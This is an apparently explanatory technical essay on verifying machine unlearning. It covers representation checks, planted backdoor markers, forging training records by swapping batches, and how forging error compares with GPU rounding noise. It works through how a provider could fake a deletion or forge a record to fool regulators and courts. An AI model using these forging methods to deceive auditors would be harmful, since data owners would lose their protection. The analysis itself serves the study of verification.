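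In measuring accuracy, the researchers counted an acceptance as correct whenever they had run an unlearning method on the model, whether or not the information was gone. A picture's representation can move far enough to pass the check even if a probe can still recover the picture's class. When the researchers retrained the model after removing only three quarters of the pictures requested for deletion, the check still accepted 84.2% of class requests and 64.7% of sample requests.

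Small requests are harder to check. Accuracy fell to 80.6% when the request covered 1% of the CIFAR10 training pictures, which is still hundreds of pictures. The published test can't work for the woman's single photograph. One deleted and one retained picture allow only two ways of assigning the labels, so the real assignment can't stand out at the 5% level. The test needs at least three deleted and three retained pictures, which allow 20 assignments.

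### What the check takes on trust

The verifier needs the genuine original model. Otherwise, the provider could fabricate a "before" model whose difference from its current model looks like deletion. To prevent this, the verifier could hold a copy of the original, or a commitment to it, from before the deletion request.

The software that runs the models must also report their activations faithfully, because a provider that controls this software can make up activations as easily as answers. The company must also deploy the same model that it submitted. Zhou, Zhu and Liu assume that the software reports faithfully, and their check does not verify which model is deployed.

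The first two measurements may work only if an honest provider retrains from the same starting values as the original model, as was done in the experiments. A new random start would give the units different roles for every picture, deleted or not, and could hide the difference these measurements are meant to detect.

The high rejection rates come from deceptions that do not change the representation. If the deleted and retained pictures are otherwise comparable, and nothing inside the model has changed specifically for the deleted ones, the permutation test should accept at most 5% of submissions. A provider that had read the paper would try to change the representation too.

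For that case the paper has an argument but no experiment. The provider doesn't know which retained and reference pictures the verifier will use, so, the authors reason, the direct way to find a convincing target is to produce a properly unlearned model and then imitate its representation. The total cost would be

$$C = C_{\text{unlearn}} + C_{\text{align}} + C_{\text{keep}} \ge C_{\text{unlearn}}$$

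where the last two terms of the sum are the costs of imitating the unlearned model and of preserving the information it lost. By this reasoning, the provider might as well submit the unlearned model.

This barrier is weak because the inequality covers only a provider that starts by making an unlearned model. The four measurements record movement, and a provider might find some other movement that satisfies them while preserving the information. Unlearning can also be fast enough that a provider that wanted to keep valuable data could easily spend the time. On CIFAR10, the approximate methods took between 85 and 252 seconds.

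The experiment closest to an adaptive attack trained the model for ten more rounds on the deleted pictures with their correct labels, which changes how the model represents them but strengthens what it has learned from them. The check rejected this 96.8% of the time for class requests and 92.9% for sample requests, so about 7% of the sample cases passed even though the training wasn't designed to pass. A provider that optimised against the four measurements would probably do better, but nobody knows by how much.

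### Markers that the provider must not recognise

The data owner can plant a marker without access to the model's internals. If the provider leaves the model unchanged and doesn't know the marker, the evidence that it hasn't deleted the data can be very strong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested Athena, a backdoor check that uses the marker's success rate in a statistical test. On CIFAR10, Athena had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of mistaking the unchanged model for one that had forgotten the marked pictures.

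They also tested a provider that retrains without the marked pictures but tries to preserve their influence by training on similar ones. Athena passed this provider 99.7% of the time on CIFAR10, almost the same rate as for honest retraining. But the model had lost the marker and most of the benefit of the deleted data. Its F1 score (a measure of classification quality) on the deleted pictures was 82.4 or 83.8, depending on how the provider chose the substitutes, compared with 83.6 after honest retraining and 100 before deletion. The result is stronger evidence that a retrained model passes Athena than that a provider can secretly keep much of the deleted data's influence this way.

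A provider that recognises a backdoor can imitate deletion more easily by disabling it. Xu and colleagues did this by briefly training a model on the marked pictures with their correct labels, without deleting any pictures. Wang and colleagues found that even when nobody deliberately tries to remove a backdoor, it can be a poor guide to what has happened to the rest of the owner's data. During approximate unlearning, the model lost the backdoor much faster than it lost accuracy on the owner's ordinary pictures. When they instead deleted only ordinary pictures by exact retraining, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time on the digits and on CIFAR10.

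*Really Unlearned?* proposes using different pictures for the deletion request and the test. The owner slightly alters some training pictures, the triggers, so that training on them makes the model misclassify another picture, the reaction. To do this, the owner adjusts the triggers until their average gradient Ψ points in nearly the same direction as the gradient Φ that would teach the model the wrong answer for the reaction picture, minimising

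$$1 - \frac{\langle \Phi, \Psi\rangle}{\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert\Psi\rVert}$$

The owner then requests deletion of the triggers. If the model starts classifying the reaction picture correctly, the owner counts the deletion as real. In the experiments, changing the model's answers on the triggers didn't affect this result, because the provider never learned which picture was the reaction.

A provider that identified the reaction picture could correct the model's answer for that picture alone and leave the triggers' influence in place. Xu and colleagues argue that identifying the picture is too difficult, because each reaction picture leads to different triggers and not every set of pictures is a set of triggers. But neither reason shows that it is hard to work back from the triggers to the reaction picture. If no two reaction pictures share a set of triggers, each set corresponds to only one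 reaction picture, and the matching gradients might help a provider find it. The method also requires a lot of data. In the main tests, the researchers altered 5% of the training set.

In *SMS*, the owner blends a faint marker, called a model seed, into genuine pictures without changing their labels. The provider trains the model to both classify and reconstruct pictures, and the owner trains a small detector to look for the seed in the reconstructions. With seeds in 0.6% of the data, the detector found them in 97.7% of the relevant CIFAR10 reconstructions before exact unlearning and in none afterwards. Training took roughly 40% longer with the check.

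The provider must agree to this training and must not know the seed, although it holds every picture that contains one. Making the seed harder to see also makes it harder to detect. In the CIFAR10 test where the seed was almost invisible, the detection rate before unlearning was only 65.7%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an untrusted server could erase the seed and leave the rest of the picture's influence intact. They expect removing a seed to have much the same effect as unlearning, since the model treats it as an ordinary feature, but they did not test this against a provider that knew the seed. They argue theoretically that reconstruction stores far more information about a picture than its label does, but this doesn't show that a model that has lost the seed has lost everything else. The owner also sees only the reconstructions that the provider returns, which the provider could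 edit just as it could edit a class score.

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, object that markers protect only the examples the owner prepared in advance, and that later fine-tuning or pruning (removing parts of the network) can destroy the markers. An update made in good faith could therefore make a picture look forgotten when it isn't. They propose a method without markers, in which a trusted third party with access to the model's parameters searches for pictures that would explain those parameters if the model had trained on them. The third party then compares the pictures recovered before and after deletion. In their experiments, some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning appeared to strengthen the influence of the examples they were supposed to remove.

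## Replacing batches in a genuine training record

A regulator with legal powers could ask the face-recognition company for its training record instead of more answers. The company has a genuine record, but the woman's picture appears in it once per epoch (one full pass through the training data). Using Thudi and colleagues' forging method, the company keeps every checkpoint and replaces only the batches that contain her picture.

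For example, a model might have a single parameter, w = 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. One batch in the record holds the woman's picture, which has a gradient of 8, and three others with gradients of 2, 3 and 3. The average gradient is 4, so the next checkpoint is 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. The company could replace her picture with one whose gradient is 7 and keep the other three. The average would then be 3.75 and the recomputed parameter would be 0.625, so the forging error would be 0.025.

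When the company swaps a single picture x* for another picture x̃, the forging error is

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\big\lVert \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w;x^*) - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w;\tilde{x}) \big\rVert$$

In a batch of 1,000 pictures instead of four, the swap from 8 to 7 would cause an error of only 0.0001.

The replay check also stops these errors from accumulating, because a verifier who computes 0.625 and accepts it as close enough to 0.6 starts the next step from the recorded 0.6. Replaying the whole record without these corrections wouldn't be a fair test, because small hardware differences also build up over a run and can leave an honest provider with quite different final parameters.

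### The forging map

Write a record as a list of pairs (w_i, x_i), where w_i is a checkpoint and x_i is the batch that leads to the next one. In this notation, a forging map B from dataset D to dataset D′ satisfies

$$B\big(\{(w_i, x_i)\}\big) = \{(w_i, \tilde{x}_i)\}, \qquad d\big(w_{i+1},\, g(w_i, \tilde{x}_i)\big) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i$$

Every new batch x̃_i comes from D′. The original record must replay exactly, while the new one may be off by up to ε at each step. If the map meets these conditions for every record that training on D could produce from a given starting point, then D′ "forges" D.

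If two datasets forge each other with ε = 0, training on either can produce exactly the same sequences of checkpoints, so inspecting the checkpoints cannot show which dataset the provider used.

### Why large batches have substitutes

Thudi and colleagues prove that close substitutes exist when batches are large enough. Let g(w, x) be the parameters after a step on one randomly chosen example x. This is a random quantity with some mean μ and a total variance σ², the sum of the variances of all the parameters. Averaging over a batch x̂ of b independent examples leaves the mean at μ and divides the variance by b. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, then gives

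$$\Pr\big(\lVert g(w,\hat{x}) - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Two independent batches therefore both land within ε of μ with probability at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}\right)^2$$

and when they do, they are at most 2ε apart.

If σ² = 1, b = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side of Chebyshev's inequality is 0.1, so two batches give results within 0.2 of each other with probability at least 0.9² = 0.81.

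The guarantee disappears once ε falls below √(σ²/b), here about 0.032, because Chebyshev's bound then exceeds 1. A guarantee at ε = 10⁻⁶ would need batches of more than a trillion examples. A small learning rate lowers the limit on ε, because σ² measures the spread of the updated parameters. If the gradients have variance 1 and η = 0.01, then σ² is 0.0001 and the limit falls to about 0.0003. Substitutes may also exist below the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

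A provider can choose among many candidate batches. Writing p for σ²/(bε²) and n for the number of batches in D′, Thudi's group bounds the chance of finding a substitute for one step by

$$(1-p)\,(1-p^{\,n})$$

The first factor is the chance that the original batch was near the mean, which does not depend on n. The second is the chance that at least one candidate lands near the mean, which quickly approaches 1 as n grows. With p = 0.1, the bound therefore never exceeds 0.9. For a whole record, the paper raises the bound to the power of the number of steps, which treats the steps as independent. Over 1,000 steps, 0.9 becomes about 10⁻⁴⁶. Using batches of a million examples instead of a thousand would raise the bound for the whole record to about 0.9.

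This task is harder than the company's because it requires replacing every batch with examples from a separately collected dataset. To remove one picture, the company only has to change one batch per epoch, and it can keep the rest of that batch.

By the paper's existence theorem, if the provider can make the batch size b as large as it likes and keep collecting examples, then for every ε > 0, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely different dataset can forge. But the company fixed its batch size before training and can't enlarge the batches in a record it already has. Using the whole dataset as each batch wouldn't work either. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that if every step uses all the data, removing some of it changes the update by a fixed amount, and there is no choice of replacement batch.

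Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question from the other side. They fix an update and ask how much of the space of possible examples would imitate it to within ε. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of that region shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where d is the number of values that describe an example and r roughly counts the directions in which changing the example barely changes its gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, making ε ten times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of 10,000. A randomly drawn example will almost never work, so Dixit and colleagues expect a forger to need strange data that a statistical test could pick out.

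The two results don't conflict, because Thudi's theorem holds ε fixed while the batch grows, and Dixit's makes ε small while the batch size stays fixed. The suggested statistical test would be useful against a provider that manufactures examples. A provider that picks from its own photographs lists only ordinary pictures, but it may not have any that come close enough.

### Searching for a substitute

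Thudi's group looked for substitute batches with a search adapted from work on data-ordering attacks. For each step that used the unwanted example, the search draws a pool of other examples from the dataset and forms M random batches from the pool. It computes the update for each batch and keeps the batch whose update gives the result closest to the recorded checkpoint.

Each replaced step costs M batch gradients. If a provider wants to remove k examples that always fall in different batches, and training ran for E epochs, the total is kEM. Retraining takes E|D|/b batch gradients, where |D| is the number of examples. Forging therefore saves computation only if

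$$kM < \frac{|D|}{b}$$

For 60,000 examples in batches of 1,000, the right-hand side is 60. Trying 200 candidates per step would take more than three times as much computation as retraining, even to remove one example. Larger batches make substitutes more accurate, but they also increase the computation this search needs relative to retraining. The provider can at least test the candidates in parallel, and it keeps exactly the model it wanted. Swapping a single example and keeping the rest of the batch takes far less computation, since each candidate then needs only one example's gradient.

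The group tried the search on LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, using a learning rate of 0.01 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of such digits. They ran 100 trials, each with a random checkpoint and a random digit to remove. With batches of 1,000, the best candidate came within about 10⁻⁶ of the recorded checkpoint, and pool size made little difference.

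Batch size mattered much more. In a separate experiment, the error fell by several orders of magnitude as batches grew to 1,000, then fell more slowly, reaching about 10⁻⁵. Exchanging individual digits in the best batch reduced the error slightly further, but the improvement levelled off after fewer than ten exchanges.

The search still found substitute batches, with errors below 10⁻⁴, when it was limited to 1,000 of the 60,000 digits. In principle, a provider could use those 1,000 to claim that it had deleted the other 59,000. But the experiments only sampled individual steps, and that claim would require replacing almost every batch in the record, including those from early in training.

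These errors look tiny partly because the check compares parameters rather than gradients. A learning rate of 0.01 shrinks every difference between gradients a hundredfold, so an error of 10⁻⁶ means that the average gradients differed by about 10⁻⁴. Averaging over a large batch shrinks the effect of a single swap further. In a batch of 1,000, replacing one digit with another whose gradient differs by 1 moves the parameters by only 10⁻⁵. A verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would accept that swap even if the forger hadn't searched for a close match.

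Suliman and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran the attacks. The error was smallest when the provider had to replace one example in a large batch, because the shared examples outweighed the difference. It grew quickly as the provider had to replace a larger share of the batch, and it was usually larger than the differences that hardware causes.

### Nearest neighbours and altered checkpoints

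Zhang and colleagues object that the unchanged checkpoints would reveal the forgery. If the company really retrained without the woman's picture, even from the same starting values, the new run would diverge from the old one at the first batch that had contained the picture, and nearly all later checkpoints would differ. A verifier who receives a new record after each of several deletion requests and finds the same parameters every time has good reason to be suspicious.

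Their version changes the checkpoints as well as the batches. It also replaces the random search with a simple rule that swaps each deleted example for the most similar remaining example with the same label:

$$\mathcal{N}(x_u, y_u) = \underset{(x,y)\,\in\, D\setminus D_u,\ y=y_u}{\arg\min}\ \lVert x - x_u \rVert$$

Here D_u is the deleted data and (x_u, y_u) is one deleted example with its label. If the woman deletes one picture and keeps the others, the substitute is another picture of her. If she deletes all of them, no picture with her label remains and the rule fails.

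In theory, if moving an example by one unit of distance changes the resulting parameters by at most L, then any neighbour within ε/L is certain to pass the check. But Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between the distance between examples and the forging error, so this guarantee may be too loose to be useful for real images. In Zhang's own comparison on MNIST, neighbours matched the original gradient better than the best of a few random batches and about as well as the best of 50, and they were much faster to find.

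*zkUnlearner* (2025) treats both strategies as ways to win a "forgery game". The provider wins if it finds any non-empty batch of retained data whose update is within ε of the original, even if the new batch is a different size. A record that fixes the batch size in advance would rule out replacements of a different size.

Zhang's method handles each step separately. If the batch contained deleted data, the provider substitutes the neighbours and recomputes the next checkpoint from the old one. Otherwise, the provider keeps the batch and nudges the checkpoint using the gradient of one random retained example. The altered checkpoints no longer follow exactly from one another, so most steps have a small replay error.

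In tests with three networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, these errors stayed below 10⁻³ in most steps. The researchers considered 10⁻³ small for networks of that size, but they didn't compare the errors with those of an honest replay.

The saving depends on how many batches contain deleted data. If that share is p_u, the cost as a fraction of retraining, on a single processor, is

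$$p_u + \frac{1-p_u}{b}$$

For one deleted picture out of 50,000 and batches of 128, that is about 1%. If the request covers 2% of the pictures, most batches contain at least one of them, so the fraction rises to about 93%. The provider can still finish sooner by working on many steps at once, which ordinary training doesn't allow.

The model at the end of the altered record had forgotten almost nothing. Its F1 score on the deleted CIFAR-10 pictures was still 100, far above that of an honestly retrained model. So under Athena, a backdoor check that uses a planted marker, the model had only about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of passing as one that had forgotten the marked pictures. A verifier who can't set a strict tolerance might still catch the provider by combining a lenient replay check with a marker.

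### Does the algorithm have to define unlearning?

Thudi and colleagues use forging to challenge a common definition of approximate unlearning, which counts a model as unlearned if its parameters are close to those that training without the data could have produced. If the dataset without the woman's picture forges the full one, the company's present model already meets this definition without any change. The same model would then be both unlearned and not unlearned.

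Examining the whole record doesn't resolve the contradiction, because the genuine and forged records contain the same checkpoints. The group concludes that only the algorithm the provider ran can define unlearning, not the final parameters or the record, and that outsiders need a way to check that the provider ran it. They compare this with differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data. It sets requirements for the procedure that analyses a dataset, because no one can judge from a single published result how well people are protected.

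The argument succeeds against the definition it addresses. "Could have come from" is a very weak condition, because any choice and order of batches satisfies it, however improbable. Thudi's group say that they place no restrictions on the order of the data and that later work could add some.

Approximate unlearning may still remove the influence of deleted examples, even though forging is possible. Some methods estimate how those examples moved the parameters and apply a correction in the opposite direction. Whether the correction works depends on the quality of the estimate, which forging doesn't affect. Forging undermines the inference from "these parameters are close to those of a retrained model" to "this provider removed the data". The paper goes further in places, saying its result "invalidates" the existing approximate approaches. Its closing discussion is milder and asks researchers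 to redefine unlearning with more restrictions on training.

Definitions that compare distributions of models are more robust. Suppose training always ends in one of two models, P or Q. It ends in P 90% of the time if the data includes the woman's picture, but only 10% of the time if it doesn't. The company has P, but training without her picture could also have produced it, so the weak definition is satisfied.

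Under a definition based on distributions, unlearning depends on what the company's procedure would produce over many repetitions. Doing nothing after a deletion request would leave P in place 90% of the time, whereas retraining would produce P 10% of the time, so doing nothing isn't unlearning. It would also fail the test for certified unlearning, which allows the two distributions to differ by a limited amount, if the limit were, say, a factor of two. Forging shows that training on either dataset can produce P, but not that both are equally likely to.

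Thudi and colleagues answer this by changing how batches are drawn. Suppose a forging map turns every record on the full data into a record on the reduced data. A provider could then draw batches from the reduced data with unequal probabilities, so that each sequence of batches is as likely as all the original sequences that map to it combined. The checkpoints would then have the same distribution as before the deletion. In the example, the company would train without the picture and still end in P 90% of the time.

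But the company would have changed the training algorithm to achieve this. Standard training draws batches uniformly at random, while the company would need to use the deleted picture to calculate its unequal probabilities. The construction therefore fails if the definition specifies uniform draws, and a definition that leaves the drawing of batches open is empty, as Thudi's group argue. A sound definition based on distributions thus already describes an algorithm, which supports their conclusion more than it contradicts it.

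Their case is stronger on verification, because a regulator sees one model, not a distribution. Finding P is evidence that the company did nothing, since P is nine times as likely in that case as if it had retrained. But one in ten companies that honestly retrained would also end up with P. Nobody can calculate such probabilities for a real network, either. Even a method with a mathematical certificate protects the woman only if the company ran it, and a regulator can't establish that from the parameters alone.

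The same reasoning affects attempts to blame data for a model's faults. Thudi and colleagues argue that if a different dataset could have led through the same checkpoints, a biased result can't be blamed on particular training examples without further assumptions about how training worked. They seem right about what can be proved. In the example with P and Q, though, the picture still made P much more likely, and an investigator who could rerun the training many times would discover that.

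### A forged record as an answer to a membership claim

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri show in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* how a provider could use forged records to answer claims that a particular example was in its training data. They call such a record a "proof of repudiation", which certifies that the provider could feasibly have obtained the same model from a dataset without the disputed example. The same record can answer any membership test.

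A provider might want to be ready for a claim about any of its training examples. Searching for substitutes separately for each of n examples would take nM batch gradients at every training step. Kong and colleagues share the work in two ways. At each step they split the dataset into a few equal parts, κ in number, and find one good substitute batch that avoids each part. That batch then serves for every example in the part. They also build one record for each group of λ examples, leaving out the whole group. The cost per training step falls to

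$$\kappa M + \frac{n}{\lambda}$$

With 50,000 examples, 200 candidates, five parts and groups of ten, the method computes 6,000 batch gradients instead of ten million, about 1,667 times fewer. The paper gives this factor for 5,000 examples, but its formula produces only about 667 for that number. The method also works with common refinements of training, such as randomly flipping pictures and changing the learning rate over time.

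To build a record, the forger runs every training step with the substitute batches, which produces a model M′ slightly different from the deployed model, M. Kong's group accept M′ if it is close enough to M that a membership test gives the same verdict on both. By that standard, they could produce valid proofs for at least 98.8% of MNIST examples and 87.8% of CIFAR-10 examples. For the two tests designed to make few false accusations, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%. The substitute batches also used the remaining examples about equally often, so counting how often each example appeared wouldn't have revealed the selection.

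These percentages overstate how often a provider could answer a correct accusation, because the two verdicts also agree when the test misses the example in both models. In those cases, there is no accusation to answer.

When the test flags both models as trained on the example, the provider can argue that it also flags a model trained without the example. But M′ isn't representative of such models, because the provider chose the batches for M′ to imitate updates that had used the example.

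Some examples have no good substitute. In logistic regression, a simple model that weighs up the features of an example to choose between two labels, the gradient for an example x with label y is

$$\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{\top}x) - y\big)\,x$$

where the sigmoid function turns the weighted sum into a probability. The gradient is always a multiple of the example itself. Suppose the woman's picture has a bright spot in a corner where every other picture is completely black. Only her picture can change the parameter for that corner, so no selection of the others can reproduce her update. Kong and colleagues prove this for batches of one example. In a larger batch the averaging makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it.

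They expect the same difficulty with unusual examples in larger networks. People whose data resemble few others in the dataset, including members of minority groups, are more exposed to membership inference for this reason. A provider would also find it harder to deny having used their data.

Kong and colleagues argue that a valid proof raises a reasonable doubt and could get a case dismissed, which they recognise could also help a company that had misused data. But reasonable doubt is the criminal standard. Privacy and copyright claims are usually civil, and civil courts normally decide which account is more probable.

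A training record is weak evidence that a company didn't use a particular picture if a guilty company could have produced a valid record too. An honest company can nearly always supply a valid record, because it has a real one. Suppose a membership test has put the probability that the company used the picture at 79%, and that a guilty company could produce a passing record 87.8% of the time. A passing record multiplies the odds against the company by 0.878, which lowers the probability from 79% to 77%. If a stricter check let through only 1% of forged records, the same record would lower it to about 4%. Better forging therefore also harms an honest company with no other evidence, because it makes the company's real record less convincing.

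Kong's group also say that it doesn't matter how the provider made the record, since the proof only has to show that the model could have been trained without the example. But a statistical test never ruled out that possibility. The court wants to know what the provider actually did, and a record that only shows what was possible doesn't help answer that question.

The proof has practical weaknesses too. The forged dataset is one example smaller than the real one, so a claimant who knows the original size can reject it. Kong and colleagues sketch an untested way to insert an example into a record, which might restore the count. The record also exposes everyone else's training data. To avoid this, Kong and colleagues suggest a trusted examiner, a zero-knowledge proof, or a forged record that uses only public data. With public data, the provider would have to replace every batch, and the match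 would probably be worse.

Strong evidence that a model was trained on particular data would also be hard to rebut with a forged record. If the provider's record were true, the model would have had a one-in-a-million chance of ranking the publisher's planted nine-digit number among the top 1,000 without ever seeing it. Unless forged records almost never pass the check, a court should find forgery more likely than chance.

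## Telling a replaced batch from hardware noise

Honest steps often don't replay exactly, so a regulator that set the tolerance ε to zero and rejected any record with a mismatch would often reject honest records. This also lets a company that has replaced a batch blame the mismatch on its hardware. Whether the regulator should believe the company depends on how large honest mismatches are.

### Why an honest step doesn't replay exactly

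Because computers round, the order of additions can change a total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format, which near 65,504 can represent only multiples of 32. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1$$

Starting with the last two numbers gives

$$65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 65504 - 65504 = 0$$

because −65,503 rounds back to −65,504.

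A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum in a training step among many parallel threads and then combines the partial results. Auto-tuning, which selects the fastest routine just before the computation, can change the split between runs, for example because another program is using the machine.

Turning off auto-tuning fixes the order on one machine, but a different GPU may use another. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPUs differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the work differently to run fast on each. The circuits that multiply matrices differ too. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 returned the correct answer, 0.0020, and the L40S returned 0.

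The stated precision can also be misleading. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) warns that modern NVIDIA GPUs typically run "32-bit" matrix multiplications in a coarser format called TF32 unless someone disables it. Using the same type of GPU may not give identical results either. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), results are repeatable bit for bit only on GPUs with the same architecture and number of processing units, running the same version of the software toolkit.

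### The forging game

Suliman and colleagues model the regulator's problem as a game. The verifier trains a model, saves every checkpoint and picks one step t at random. The forger sees the whole record and the dataset, and must supply a batch B′ that differs from the real one in at least one example. Every example must be valid, so an image's pixel values must be between 0 and 255. The verifier then runs the replay check for step t on their own hardware, and the forger wins if the step passes.

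Suliman's group argue that an informed verifier would first measure the reproduction error and set ε no higher than the largest value observed. They call a forgery that still passes "stealthy", since its error looks like ordinary noise. Earlier papers on batch swapping mostly didn't compare forgery error with reproduction error. The company's task is harder than the game because the company has to win at every step that used the woman's picture.

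### How large the honest errors are

To measure the noise, the group trained four small networks, recomputed each step ten times from the recorded checkpoint and batch, and kept the largest distance. With ordinary 32-bit numbers and the same GPU, no reproduction error exceeded about 10⁻⁶. The largest came from a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Errors didn't grow with network size, and they varied by at most a factor of about ten for batch sizes from 50 to 2,000.

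Developers often use 16-bit formats for part of the computation to save time. A 32-bit number has 23 binary digits after the leading one, while float16 has 10 and bfloat16 only 7. The coarser formats produced much larger errors:

| Network and data | Parameters | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, Adult (tabular data) | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
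| LeNet, MNIST digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, IMDB film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not given |
| VGGmini, CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Suliman's group also replayed LeNet records on two GPUs, an RTX 4090 and an older Tesla V100. With auto-tuning on, the error was about 10⁻⁸ when the same GPU did the training and the replay, and about 10⁻⁷ when one GPU replayed the other's record. Deterministic settings reduced the error to exactly zero on the same GPU but raised it to about 10⁻⁶ across the two. The group doesn't offer a specific cause, since NVIDIA's driver code is closed.

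### How large the forging errors are

The group then ran the published attacks on the same records. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forging errors were at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in 32-bit and float16 training, and at least 100 times in bfloat16. *A Study of Privacy Preservation in Machine Learning Systems* (Suliman, 2026), a doctoral thesis covering the same experiments, gives more cautious figures of between 100 and 100,000 times, and at least ten times in bfloat16. A verifier could still catch these forgeries in 32-bit training, but a factor of ten in bfloat16 leaves little margin for error about the hardware.

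Replacing a single example gave much less consistent results. In 32-bit training with batches of 2,000, the forging error ranged from about ten times the reproduction error to nearly 100,000 times. Much of this variation depended on the model's loss on the replaced example. An example the model already handles well has a small loss and gradient, so the forger can swap it for another with a small gradient without changing the update much. Early in training, when gradients are large, the attacks often couldn't find a good match. The woman's picture appears in every epoch, including the first, so the company can't forge only the steps where a good match is easy to find.

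Larger batches shrink the effect of a swap but not the hardware noise. With a learning rate of 0.01 and two gradients that differ by 1, the forging error is 0.01/b, which is within the tolerance only if

$$b \ge \frac{0.01}{\varepsilon}$$

At LeNet's 32-bit noise level of 10⁻⁸, that requires a batch of a million examples. At 10⁻⁶, the level between GPUs with deterministic settings, it requires 10,000, and at the bfloat16 level of 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, only about 150. This fits the experiments, in which forgers came closest to success when they replaced one example in a bfloat16 batch of 100. Their errors ranged from no larger than the noise to about ten times larger, and varied with the example and the stage of training.

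Forging first looked practical when Thudi and colleagues reported a forging error of about 10⁻⁶, "before adding the noise introduced by hardware". They left open how large ε should be. For the same network, batch size and learning rate, Suliman's group measured honest errors of 10⁻⁸ on one GPU and 10⁻⁷ between two, so the error from Thudi's best substitutes was ten to a hundred times too large. It would match the noise only in the deterministic comparison between GPUs.

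Thudi's figure may also be optimistic, because the group used checkpoints saved at the end of an epoch, when the model had seen all the data at least once and many losses would already have been low. The altered checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues proposed look even weaker, because the 10⁻³ they considered small is a thousand times the largest error that Suliman's group saw in honest 32-bit training on one GPU.

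### Should the tolerance be zero?

Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that no substitute batch could exactly reproduce any of the checkpoints they sampled, although earlier methods would have counted those checkpoints as forgeable. According to Suliman's group, Baluta and colleagues hold that a verifier with the original random seeds, software and hardware should get no error, because the computation is deterministic. On this view, any error would be evidence of foul play, and every published batch-swapping attack would fail.

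Baluta's group also found that small errors grow during training and lead to noticeably different final models. The records that Kong and colleagues built would pass the replay check because each step was computed as recorded, but a verifier can therefore expose them by comparing each record's last checkpoint with the deployed parameters.

Suliman and colleagues agree that zero tolerance is possible with the original machine and software, and they found zero error on the same GPU. They also agree that it may be necessary for uses such as medical models, but they object to it as a general rule because the original hardware is often unavailable.

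In their example, a verifier replays LeNet steps on an RTX 4090, sees errors of about 10⁻⁸, and sets the tolerance ε to 10⁻⁸. An honest provider then submits a record made on a V100. The steps replay with errors of up to 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the tolerance, so the verifier rejects a genuine record. That error was measured with deterministic settings. With auto-tuning on, it would be about 10⁻⁷, still ten times the tolerance.

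Raising ε to 10⁻⁶ would let the honest record pass, but it would also help a forger. With batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, the gradients of two swapped examples could then differ by 0.01 instead of 0.0001. A dishonest provider might claim to have used rare hardware, so that the verifier couldn't measure the noise and would have to guess a large ε.

A verifier who can borrow a V100 can measure the noise directly. Zero tolerance requires both the right GPU and a provider who used deterministic settings during training. If auto-tuning was on, the record doesn't show the order in which the machine added the numbers, and even an honest replay on the same GPU is off by about 10⁻⁸. Baluta's rule therefore makes sense if a regulator announces it before training. A court that applied it to older records would wrongly condemn honest companies that had trained with auto-tuning on.

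A verifier without the original hardware could also compare the steps of a record with one another. If the company replaced only one batch per epoch, most steps are genuine and show the normal noise of its machine, so a forged step with a much larger error would stand out. The verifier would have to replay many steps to see this, and the company could try to hide the forged steps by adding small errors to the rest.

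### Removing the noise

Some companies already train deterministically for reasons such as finding out why a run went wrong, and *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard practice in the industry. It can slow training, since fixing the order of sums in attention, a central operation in language models, lowers throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's scheduling method makes the backward pass of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast. But this kind of determinism gives the same result only on the same kind of machine.

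Srivastava and colleagues found a way to make training match across different GPUs. The provider computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32-bit after each layer, which removes most of the noise because the noise starts in the last digits. Rounding fails when the two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, the provider might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor computes 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The provider therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor uses that record to round down too.

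The auditor can't copy every rounding decision, however. If the provider computes 2.9999 and rounds up to 3, an auditor who computes 3.0001 and also rounds up gets 4. So the provider records a rounding direction only for values far enough from the number they round to.

With this method, the group got identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU when training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for ResNet-50 was 96 megabytes per step after compression, so the full run of 100 epochs would fill about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody knew in advance which values would need correcting.

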